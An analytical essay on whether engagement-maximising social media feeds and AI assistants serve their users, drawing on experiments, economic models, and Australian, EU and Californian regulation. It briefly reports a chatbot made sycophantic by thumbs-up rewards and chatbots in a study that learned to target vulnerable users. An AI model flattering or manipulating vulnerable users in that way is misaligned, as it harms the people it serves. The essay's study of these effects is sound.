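A general question about well-being may be too broad to detect a feed's effect. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, asked about individual posts instead. For each of 806 American Twitter users, in February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets the platform's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which feed each came from.

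| | Algorithm compared with chronological feed, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. Twitter's internal tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. So for political content, the feed that held people's attention longer was the one they said they liked less.

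Milli and colleagues also came closer than the other experiments to building an aligned feed. For each user, they picked the ten tweets she most wanted to see from the roughly 20 she had rated. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, mostly because it dropped tweets from the other political side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on her opponents stayed about as common. The 2022 Facebook audit that Kleinberg et al. cite found the reverse for race and religion, where engagement favoured people's own group but their stated preferences didn't. Users' preference for their own political side may be a considered one, in which case serving their considered wishes would not necessarily make politics less hostile.

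We can't tell from this exercise how much better off users would be with such a feed. Nobody used it, and it necessarily scores well on stated preference because Milli and colleagues chose its tweets that way. About half of the tweets came from the engagement algorithm, whereas a platform ranking by stated preference could search all of its posts.

### Instagram's case for its algorithm

Platforms have far better data on these questions than outside researchers do. In September 2026, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, told journalists in Australia that engagement can fall by as much as 50% on a chronological feed, and that satisfaction also falls sharply (Constantin, 2026, *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*). The Australian government was then consulting on an opt-out from algorithmic feeds. Mosseri said the declines happen because posts from companies, brands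 and publishers overwhelm a chronological feed. He also expected harm to creators who rely on the app to reach an audience (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram Chief warns against eliminating algorithms*).

Earlier company tests also found that chronological feeds reduced use, though by less. *Bonsai* (2025), which describes a system that lets people design their own feeds, cites two of these tests. People whom Twitter kept on a chronological feed were seeing about 38% fewer posts a day by November 2021. When Meta tried partly chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. These figures don't contradict Mosseri's, since they measure different things and his is an upper limit.

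A fall in engagement does not by itself show whether users are better or worse off. In the A/B game, replacing A with B cuts the user's time by two-thirds and makes her better off. Constantin similarly objects that the Australian bill exists because legislators regard time on the platform as the harm, so the outcome Mosseri warns about is the one they want.

That objection doesn't address Mosseri's point about satisfaction, which some of the independent evidence supports. Users in Milli and colleagues' study slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, and users in Stray and colleagues' study were less happy with the alternatives. But a chronological feed is a crude alternative, so Mosseri can be right about both engagement and satisfaction even if Instagram falls short of the aligned benchmark.

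To interpret a drop in satisfaction, we would also need to know what the company asked, how soon after the change it asked, and whether it assigned people to the chronological feed or they chose it. Timing matters because the feed's content depends on the old ranking. Constantin argues that brands post so much because the ranked feed rewarded them for it. If Instagram switched everyone to a chronological feed, brands might post less, or they might post even more to stay at the top. We can't learn which from a small trial, because brands would keep posting as before.

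In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), a simulated chronological feed reduced retweets by 1.5 per user on average, although engagement rose in a third of the runs. The simulation let users see only the prominent accounts they had already retweeted, so it couldn't show how they would find new ones.

### Minutes that users regret

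Comparisons between feeds don't show whether people spend too long on all of them. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the harm comes from time that users would, on reflection, have chosen not to spend. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimated the amount of such time in *Digital Addiction* (2022). In 2020, they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook advertisements and tracked how much they used Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers on their phones.

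Researchers offered a random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, it was still 12 minutes a day lower than in the control group, which suggests that use is partly habit. Another random group received a tool for setting daily limits on each app, with no reward for using it. In this group, 89% set limits, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. People were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. People with no self-control problem would have no reason to pay for a tool that locks them out of their own apps.

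Allcott and colleagues combine these results in a model and estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day on average. The estimate is less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

In a 2026 policy brief, also called *Digital addiction*, the same economists put the loss at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across the United States. That is only about 28 cents for each hour of excess use. Most of the excess minutes therefore seem to be nearly worth having, whereas in Kleinberg and colleagues' examples unwanted viewing is a complete waste of the user's time. The brief compares the loss with estimates that a single platform gives Americans between $50 billion and over $300 billion a year in benefits. On these figures, the average user is worse off than under the aligned benchmark but much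 better off than with her outside option.

The experiment took place early in the pandemic, so the estimate predates the spread of short videos across most platforms, and the economists say that such feeds may be among the most engaging designs in social media. They also guided participants through setting their limits, so adding the tool to an app without that guidance would probably achieve less. The 48 minutes measure the user's lack of self-control, whatever its cause. Because the experiment didn't vary the ranking, we can't tell from it how many of those minutes the optimiser is responsible for.

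Estimates of well-being are less favourable to the platforms than estimates in dollars. In a 2020 study, people who left Facebook for four weeks rated their well-being 0.09 standard deviations higher. In a 2025 study, five additional weeks away from Facebook or Instagram raised a related index by about 0.05. These gains are small, but they come from giving up something that users would want to be paid to lose.

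### Leaving alone and leaving together

Part of the explanation may be that leaving a platform alone is different from leaving it with friends. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 1,000 American college students in 2023, some about TikTok and others about Instagram. They asked how much money each student would need to deactivate her account for four weeks. They then asked how much she would need to accept, or would pay for, the deactivation of all participating students' accounts at her university, including her own. The researchers told students that some of these choices might be carried out, so the students had a reason to answer honestly.

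| | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

Bursztyn and colleagues explain the difference by separating two outside options. The usual measure of a product's value compares using it with being the only person who doesn't, while their alternative compares using it with a world where nobody does. If we set the value of that world at 0, the averages imply the following.

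| Situation | Average TikTok user | Average Instagram user |
|---|---|---|
| All participating students give it up | $0 | $0 |
| She and the others use it | −$24 | −$6 |
| The others use it and she doesn't | −$79 | −$53 |

Each student is right to stay as long as the others do, so this is an equilibrium, but the average student would be better off if they all left. The most common reason users gave for staying on a platform they wanted to deactivate was fear of missing out. *Product market traps in social media* (2026), a policy brief by the same economists, adds that many non-users would also pay to shut the platforms down, including 83% of those who don't use TikTok.

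As a check, the economists ran the same experiment on map apps, where being the only person without one carries no social penalty. Students valued the existence of map apps highly, so the negative results for TikTok and Instagram don't simply reflect a dislike of technology companies or of other people's phone use.

The exact share of trapped users is uncertain. Among TikTok users, 60% would have paid for a four-week shutdown on campus, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without TikTok when asked directly. Among Instagram users, 46% would have paid for a shutdown, while 57% said they would prefer a world without Instagram. Only about half of the people who started the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and students may be more afraid of missing out than older people. Students in the Instagram survey gave the shutdown about a 45% chance of happening, but those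 who thought it more likely valued the platform's existence even less.

These results weaken the reassuring comparison in Allcott and colleagues' brief. Estimates of a platform's benefit to its users usually take everyone else's use as given, so they count relief from being left out as a benefit. In Bursztyn and colleagues' experiment, correcting for this turned a large average gain into a loss. But the correction concerns the platform's existence rather than its ranking, and a messaging service with no learning system could trap its users in the same way. An optimiser could make the trap worse, for example by reminding non-users of what they are missing, and Bursztyn and colleagues point out that companies have an incentive to do this.

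### What outsiders can't observe

Most of this research measures the effect of changing a few people's feeds while everyone else's stay the same. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a new ranking, so their experiment was probably long enough to show how users adapt, but not how creators would.

Access limits the evidence further. Browser extensions work on desktop computers, but most people use social media on their phones. Gauthier and colleagues could run their experiment without X's help only because X let users choose their feed. Researchers who work with a company get better access, but they depend on its cooperation. Participants also drop out of studies. More than 17,000 people installed Stray and colleagues' extension, but the final survey received 3,739 responses.

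Average effects close to zero don't rule out severe harm to a small minority, such as the vulnerable 2% of simulated users whom Williams and Carroll's chatbots targeted.

### Which predictions have held up

Two predictions of Kleinberg and colleagues' model have some support. The first is that engagement can rise without any detectable gain in well-being, as it did when people on X switched to the algorithmic feed. The second is that many users want to limit their own later use, as the demand for screen-time limits shows.

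The prediction that a platform will push its users down to their outside option looks wrong for the average user. If it were right, people would leave for almost nothing, but 92% of TikTok users and 86% of Instagram users in the student samples wanted payment to leave while others stayed. The simplest models leave out that real platforms know each user's preferences imperfectly, face rivals, and get much of their value from other people. The average student is also worse off than if the platform didn't exist, which can't happen to a rational user in those models because they treat the outside option as fixed.

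Other predictions remain untested on live platforms. None of these studies shows whether feeds hold back useful items to prolong a visit, as in Hébert and Zhong's model, or build up a user's habit to exploit it later, as in Deng and colleagues' game. None tests Immorlica and colleagues' claim that users can be better off with random ranking than with engagement ranking once creators have adapted. Researchers have tested whether users adjust their behaviour to steer an algorithm and whether chatbots can change opinions, but mostly on systems they built or adapted.

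The most direct test of the conflict would be to train two recommenders on the same platform's data, one to maximise engagement and the other to maximise what users later say was worth their time, and assign people to them at random. A platform could run this test on its whole catalogue, whereas Stray and colleagues' extension had to start from the 30 to 50 posts that the platform's algorithm had already selected.

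## Changing the platform's objective or limiting its choices

Users and rivals can influence an optimiser only through its predictions of how they will respond. A company or a legislature can change the optimiser's side of the game directly by giving the optimiser a different reward, changing how the platform earns money, or restricting what the optimiser may do.

### A better feed for almost no engagement

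A platform gives up little by changing its reward if its feed serves users badly because the platform knows too little about them. In *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024) model a platform that shows a user two items per visit. She picks one or neither. Popular items are worth 1 to everyone on average. Niche items are worth a lot to a few fans and −1 to everyone else, averaging 0 across all users. If 1% of users are fans, for example, a niche item is worth 99 to each of them. Picking neither is worth 0. All these values vary randomly from visit to visit, so a user sometimes picks a type of item she usually likes less.

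Engagement is how often a user picks anything, and her utility is the value of what she picks. A user who sees two popular items picks one of them on 84% of visits. If one of the two items is niche and she isn't a fan of niche items, she picks something on only 76% of visits. Besbes and colleagues prove that when fans are rare enough, a platform maximises engagement by showing everyone only popular items, which means it never finds out who the fans are.

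Their alternative is an algorithm called PEAR, which works in three steps:

1. Show the user one popular item and one niche item.
2. After each visit, use Bayes' rule to update the probability that she is a fan.
3. Keep showing one of each while that probability is at least as high as it was at the start. If it falls below that, show her only popular items from then on.

A fan would almost never pass over a niche item, so the trial ends the first time a user does. A user who isn't a fan picks the niche item by chance about 9% of the time, so her trial lasts 1.1 visits on average. Nearly all the lost engagement therefore occurs on the first visit, while fans benefit on every visit. The table compares PEAR with showing only popular items, for the case where fans are very rare.

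| Visits the platform in effect looks ahead | Change in engagement | Change in average utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 10 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 100 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 1,000 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

Only the fans of niche items gain utility. In a group of 100 users with one fan, the fan's utility rises from about 1.9 to 99 per visit, while each of the others loses about 0.5 once. The size of the average gain depends on the assumption that the utility of niche items averages 0 across users, so each fan gains more when fans are rarer. Besbes and colleagues also simulated less extreme tastes, using a simpler policy that needs no information about what the items are worth. It shows a mix for a fixed number of visits, then shows whichever type the user picked more often. With a far-sighted platform, this policy again raised utility substantially when few users liked niche items,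 and engagement hardly changed.

### Why a platform might not adopt it

A platform could adopt PEAR out of self-interest, because fans who see niche items pick something on nearly every visit instead of 84% of them. Under the model's formulas, a platform that plans 100 visits ahead gains engagement overall if more than about one user in 160 is a fan, while a platform that plans ten visits ahead needs more than about one in 17.

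A company that judges changes by short trials would still reject it, since a single-visit trial would show a 10.6% loss. The loss also grows with the number of niches, an effect that Besbes and colleagues leave for later work. If the platform looked 100 visits ahead and had to try 50 niches one at a time, it would lose about 4.5% of its engagement from a user who liked none of them.

The user in this model picks an item only if it is worth more to her than leaving, so she and the platform both gain when she finds something she loves. In the A/B game, by contrast, the platform loses 20 of its 30 minutes by showing B, the item that is better for her, however well it knows her tastes. If the company rewarded its optimiser for minutes plus some multiple of her welfare, the optimiser would switch to B only if the reward counted each point of welfare as more than 20 minutes. Few companies would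 choose that weight voluntarily. According to Constantin, Meta has presented the extra time that its AI makes people spend on Instagram as a success.

The company would also need a measure of welfare that the optimiser couldn't raise without making users better off. OpenAI tried to reward what users liked by using thumbs-up ratings, which may have helped make ChatGPT sycophantic.

### Charging users instead of advertisers

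A platform funded by subscriptions has no direct reason to waste its users' time, but a subscription can improve the feed and still leave the user worse off. Suppose that each point of welfare in the A/B game is worth $1 to the user and that advertisers pay 10 cents for each minute she stays. Suppose also that the platform knows what each item is worth to her and has no rivals.

| Source of revenue | Item shown | Platform earns | User gets, after paying |
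|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | A | $3 | $3 |
| Subscription | B | $4 | $0 |
| Both | A | $6 | $0 |

If the platform earns money only from subscriptions, it shows the user B and charges her the full value of B, as Hébert and Zhong's platform would. If it can also carry advertisements, it goes back to showing A, charges her $3 for access and earns another $3 from advertisers. So a subscription removes the incentive to show A only if the platform stops advertising to her. She keeps some of the benefit only if a rival or her private information limits the price.

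AI assistants now combine subscription and advertising revenue. When ChatGPT first carried advertisements, users could avoid them by paying for a higher plan or accepting fewer free messages a day. In *Monetizing Intelligence*, Ji, Xu and Feng (2026) model a monopoly platform that sets each plan's quality, advertising and price together. Users differ in how much they value quality, and the platform can't tell them apart. Better answers cost more to produce but make advertisements more valuable, for instance because the assistant better understands what the user wants to buy. Advertisements make the answers less useful, because sponsors may skew them or because users hold back personal details. In a survey the paper cites, 27% of 1,000 American users of AI assistants said advertising would make them less willing to use personalisation.

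Without advertising, the platform gives nothing useful to the users who value quality least. They would pay a little for a basic plan, but keener users could switch to it too, so the platform would have to lower the price of its better plans. If users' valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the platform shuts out the bottom half. Advertising revenue can make it worthwhile to serve some of these people.

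Other users are worse off as a result, including those who never see an advertisement. A subscriber might value the ad-free plan at $20 a month and a $5 middle plan at $12. She would gain $7 from the middle plan, so the platform can charge her at most $13 for the ad-free one. If advertisements make the middle plan worth only $9 to her, she would gain $4 from it, and the platform can charge her $16 for the same ad-free service. Ji and colleagues find that some users on the plans with the most advertising are better off than they would be if the platform sold only subscriptions, while users on partly ad-supported and ad-free plans are worse off.

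### How much advertising to allow

Ji and colleagues find that in some settings a moderate cap on advertising is better for users as a whole than either no cap or a ban. A simplified example with one free plan shows why. The platform earns 10 × advertising × quality and spends ½ × quality² on producing that quality. Advertising at the maximum level spoils 80% of the quality, and lower levels spoil proportionately less.

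| Advertising allowed, as a share of the maximum | Quality the platform chooses | User gets | Platform's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (ban) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| 62.5% | 6.25 | 3.1 | 19.5 |
| 100% (no cap) | 10 | 2.0 | 50 |

The best cap for the user is 62.5%, which raises her payoff by more than half but costs the platform 61% of its profit. A cap of 10% lowers her payoff from 2.0 to 0.9, because good answers then bring in so little money that the platform cuts quality from 10 to 1. A regulator who assumed that quality would stay at 10 would expect her payoff to rise to 9.2.

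The best cap depends on how much advertising spoils the service and on whether the platform can pay for quality in another way. In the full model, a cap also makes the cheaper plans more attractive, which forces the platform to offer premium subscribers a better deal. A tight cap is therefore less risky for users who already pay for good service than for users who would get nothing without advertising.

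Cheaper computing can reduce advertising without a rule requiring it. In Ji and colleagues' model, the platform shows fewer advertisements to users on partly ad-supported plans as quality becomes cheaper to provide, because interrupting a better service destroys more value. Its total advertising revenue can still rise if costs fall far enough, because the remaining advertisements are worth more.

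### A right to switch off the ranking

Australia's Parliament legislated for a choice of feed when it passed the Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026 on 25 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way*, which describes the September draft, says platforms will have to notify new and existing users and ask them to choose a default feed, either one that includes personalised recommendations or one drawn from the friends and creators they follow. The choice is for people over 16, because Australia bans younger children from social media. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) reports a 12-month transition for the wider duty of care. The minister will make later rules on which services must offer the choice and how the controls must work.

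In the models, this right gives the user a new outside option within the platform. In the variant of the A/B game where A is worth −4 to her, B is worth 4, and the platform commits to a mix before she opens the app, the platform showed A half the time and left her with 0 on average. If she can switch to a feed of followed accounts that is worth 2 to her but gives the platform only a few minutes of her time, the platform has to make its recommendations worth at least 2 to keep her on them.

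| Value of the followed-accounts feed to her | A's share of the recommended feed | Platform's minutes | User gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 44% | 18.75 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 25% | 15 | 2 |

She gains from the right without using it, so a count of how many people switch would understate its effect. But the platform also runs the alternative feed, and in this example it gains 2.5 minutes for every point by which it makes that feed worse. The government's description specifies which accounts supply the posts but, as GeekRadar points out, not how the platform orders them. A platform could put her friends' posts below those of the busiest brands she follows. The value of the right may depend on the minister's rules on controls.

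The right to an unranked feed also doesn't help the user in the original game, where A is worth 3 to her. She prefers the ranked feed, which shows A, to the unranked feed, which is worth 2. To get the 4 that B is worth, she would need a better-ranked feed.

Much will depend on how platforms present the choice. Pearlman (2026) reports in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* that most experts would have preferred personalised feeds to be off until users asked for them. On X, most participants in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment had stayed with the algorithmic default. Australia's notification at least forces people to decide, and their choice lasts. GeekRadar notes that an app could already have a good "Following" tab and still return users to recommendations every time they opened the app.

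The EU adopted a similar rule earlier, in its 2022 Digital Services Act. The act requires platforms to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations, and the largest platforms must also offer at least one ranking that doesn't rely on a profile of the user. That ranking can still favour posts that are popular in general, so the rule limits what the optimiser may infer about the user without changing what the optimiser maximises.

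### Banning particular designs

Some laws forbid an action. California has banned personalised feeds and autoplay for under-16s (Stanciuc, 2026, *California has banned personalised feeds for under-16s*). This protects a user who can't resist a design even when she has the right to switch it off. In the A/B game, a ban on A makes the optimiser show B if it has nothing else to show. But it may also have an item C that keeps her for 20 minutes and is worth 1 to her. Before the ban, it did not show C because A kept her longer. After the ban, it shows C, and her payoff falls from 3 to 1 instead of rising to 4. A learning system will find such substitutes without anyone at the company looking for a loophole.

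A legislature can respond by banning a type of effect instead of a list of designs. The European Commission proposed both in its Digital Fairness Act, published on 11 November 2026. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10 would prohibit online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The Digital Services Act already has a similar prohibition, but it covers only online platforms and exempts practices covered by other EU laws. The new prohibition would apply to every business that sells to consumers through an online interface. An annex would list designs that are always illegal, and the Commission could add to it without a new act of Parliament and Council. In the example, the Commission could add C after discovering it. The general prohibition might cover C immediately,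 but companies and courts would have to work out what counts as distortion.

The proposal would also give users an off switch for addictive features (Stanciuc, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). An adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights welcomes much of the proposal but objects that it leaves too much of the work to users (Domínguez de Olazábal, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, 2026). The models of impulsive users support that objection, because the people who most need the switch may be the least likely to use it mid-session. However, most people set limits when Allcott and colleagues guided them through a tool for doing so.

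The Commission estimates that its measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time, or about €30 per EU resident. The estimate also covers matters such as subscriptions and influencer marketing, so it is a poor measure of the harm from feeds alone. The proposal isn't law, and Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions on it. It would apply 12 months after entering into force.

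### Limits on what the optimiser may infer

The Digital Fairness Act would also restrict the use of personal data. Businesses couldn't target advertisements by profiling people they knew "with reasonable certainty" to be minors, or by using sensitive data such as health information. They also couldn't use profiling to set prices in ways likely to harm people they knew to be minors or vulnerable. In its impact assessment, the Commission had favoured a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog found no such ban in the Act's article on advertising.

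The knowledge requirement works poorly for systems that learn. A company's system could learn to target vulnerable users, as Williams and Carroll's chatbots did, without the company knowing who those users are. If the law required companies to find out who was vulnerable, they would have to collect more sensitive data, which the proposal expressly avoids requiring for minors and vulnerable people.

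A single platform can take less from its users when it knows less about them, but personalisation can help users when assistants compete. The case for limiting what platforms infer about users is therefore strongest where users have few alternatives, and the models don't support a general ban on personalisation.

### Disclosure and audits

Disclosure can help a naive user, but only up to the value of her outside option. In the variant where A is worth −4, a user who believed it was worth 3 got −4, and the platform got 30 minutes. If she learned A's true value from a label, she would stay away unless the platform cut A's share to half. She would then get 0, and the platform would get 20 minutes.

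Companies have a reason to resist even this much disclosure. Ji and colleagues cite an experiment in which labelling a product as an advertisement lowered people's trust in an AI assistant, even though they had asked for that product. An assistant that discloses its sponsorship may lose users to a sponsored one that doesn't, so a disclosure rule has to cover both.

An audit checks the optimiser's behaviour directly instead of relying on the company's description of it. Australia's draft required platforms to document how they deal with identified risks and to ensure their measures keep working. California's new laws require independent audits of companion chatbots. If a system harms only 2% of its users, an auditor who examines 50 users at random has a 36% chance of missing every victim. Examining 150 reduces that chance to 5%, but the auditor still has to recognise the harm in the three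 or so victims typically in the sample.

Even a reliable audit won't deter a platform from breaking a rule unless the penalty outweighs the gain. Australia's maximum is A$109.2 million or 5% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and a court sets the actual amount. For a company with a turnover of A$4 billion, the maximum is A$200 million. If a forbidden design earned that company A$50 million, even the maximum fine would deter it only if it thought the chance of having to pay was more than one in four. *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026) reports that the law also aims to let people sue platforms whose design harms them, which would add to the expected cost. The Digital Fairness Act would let the Commission itself fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for infringements that are widespread across the EU.
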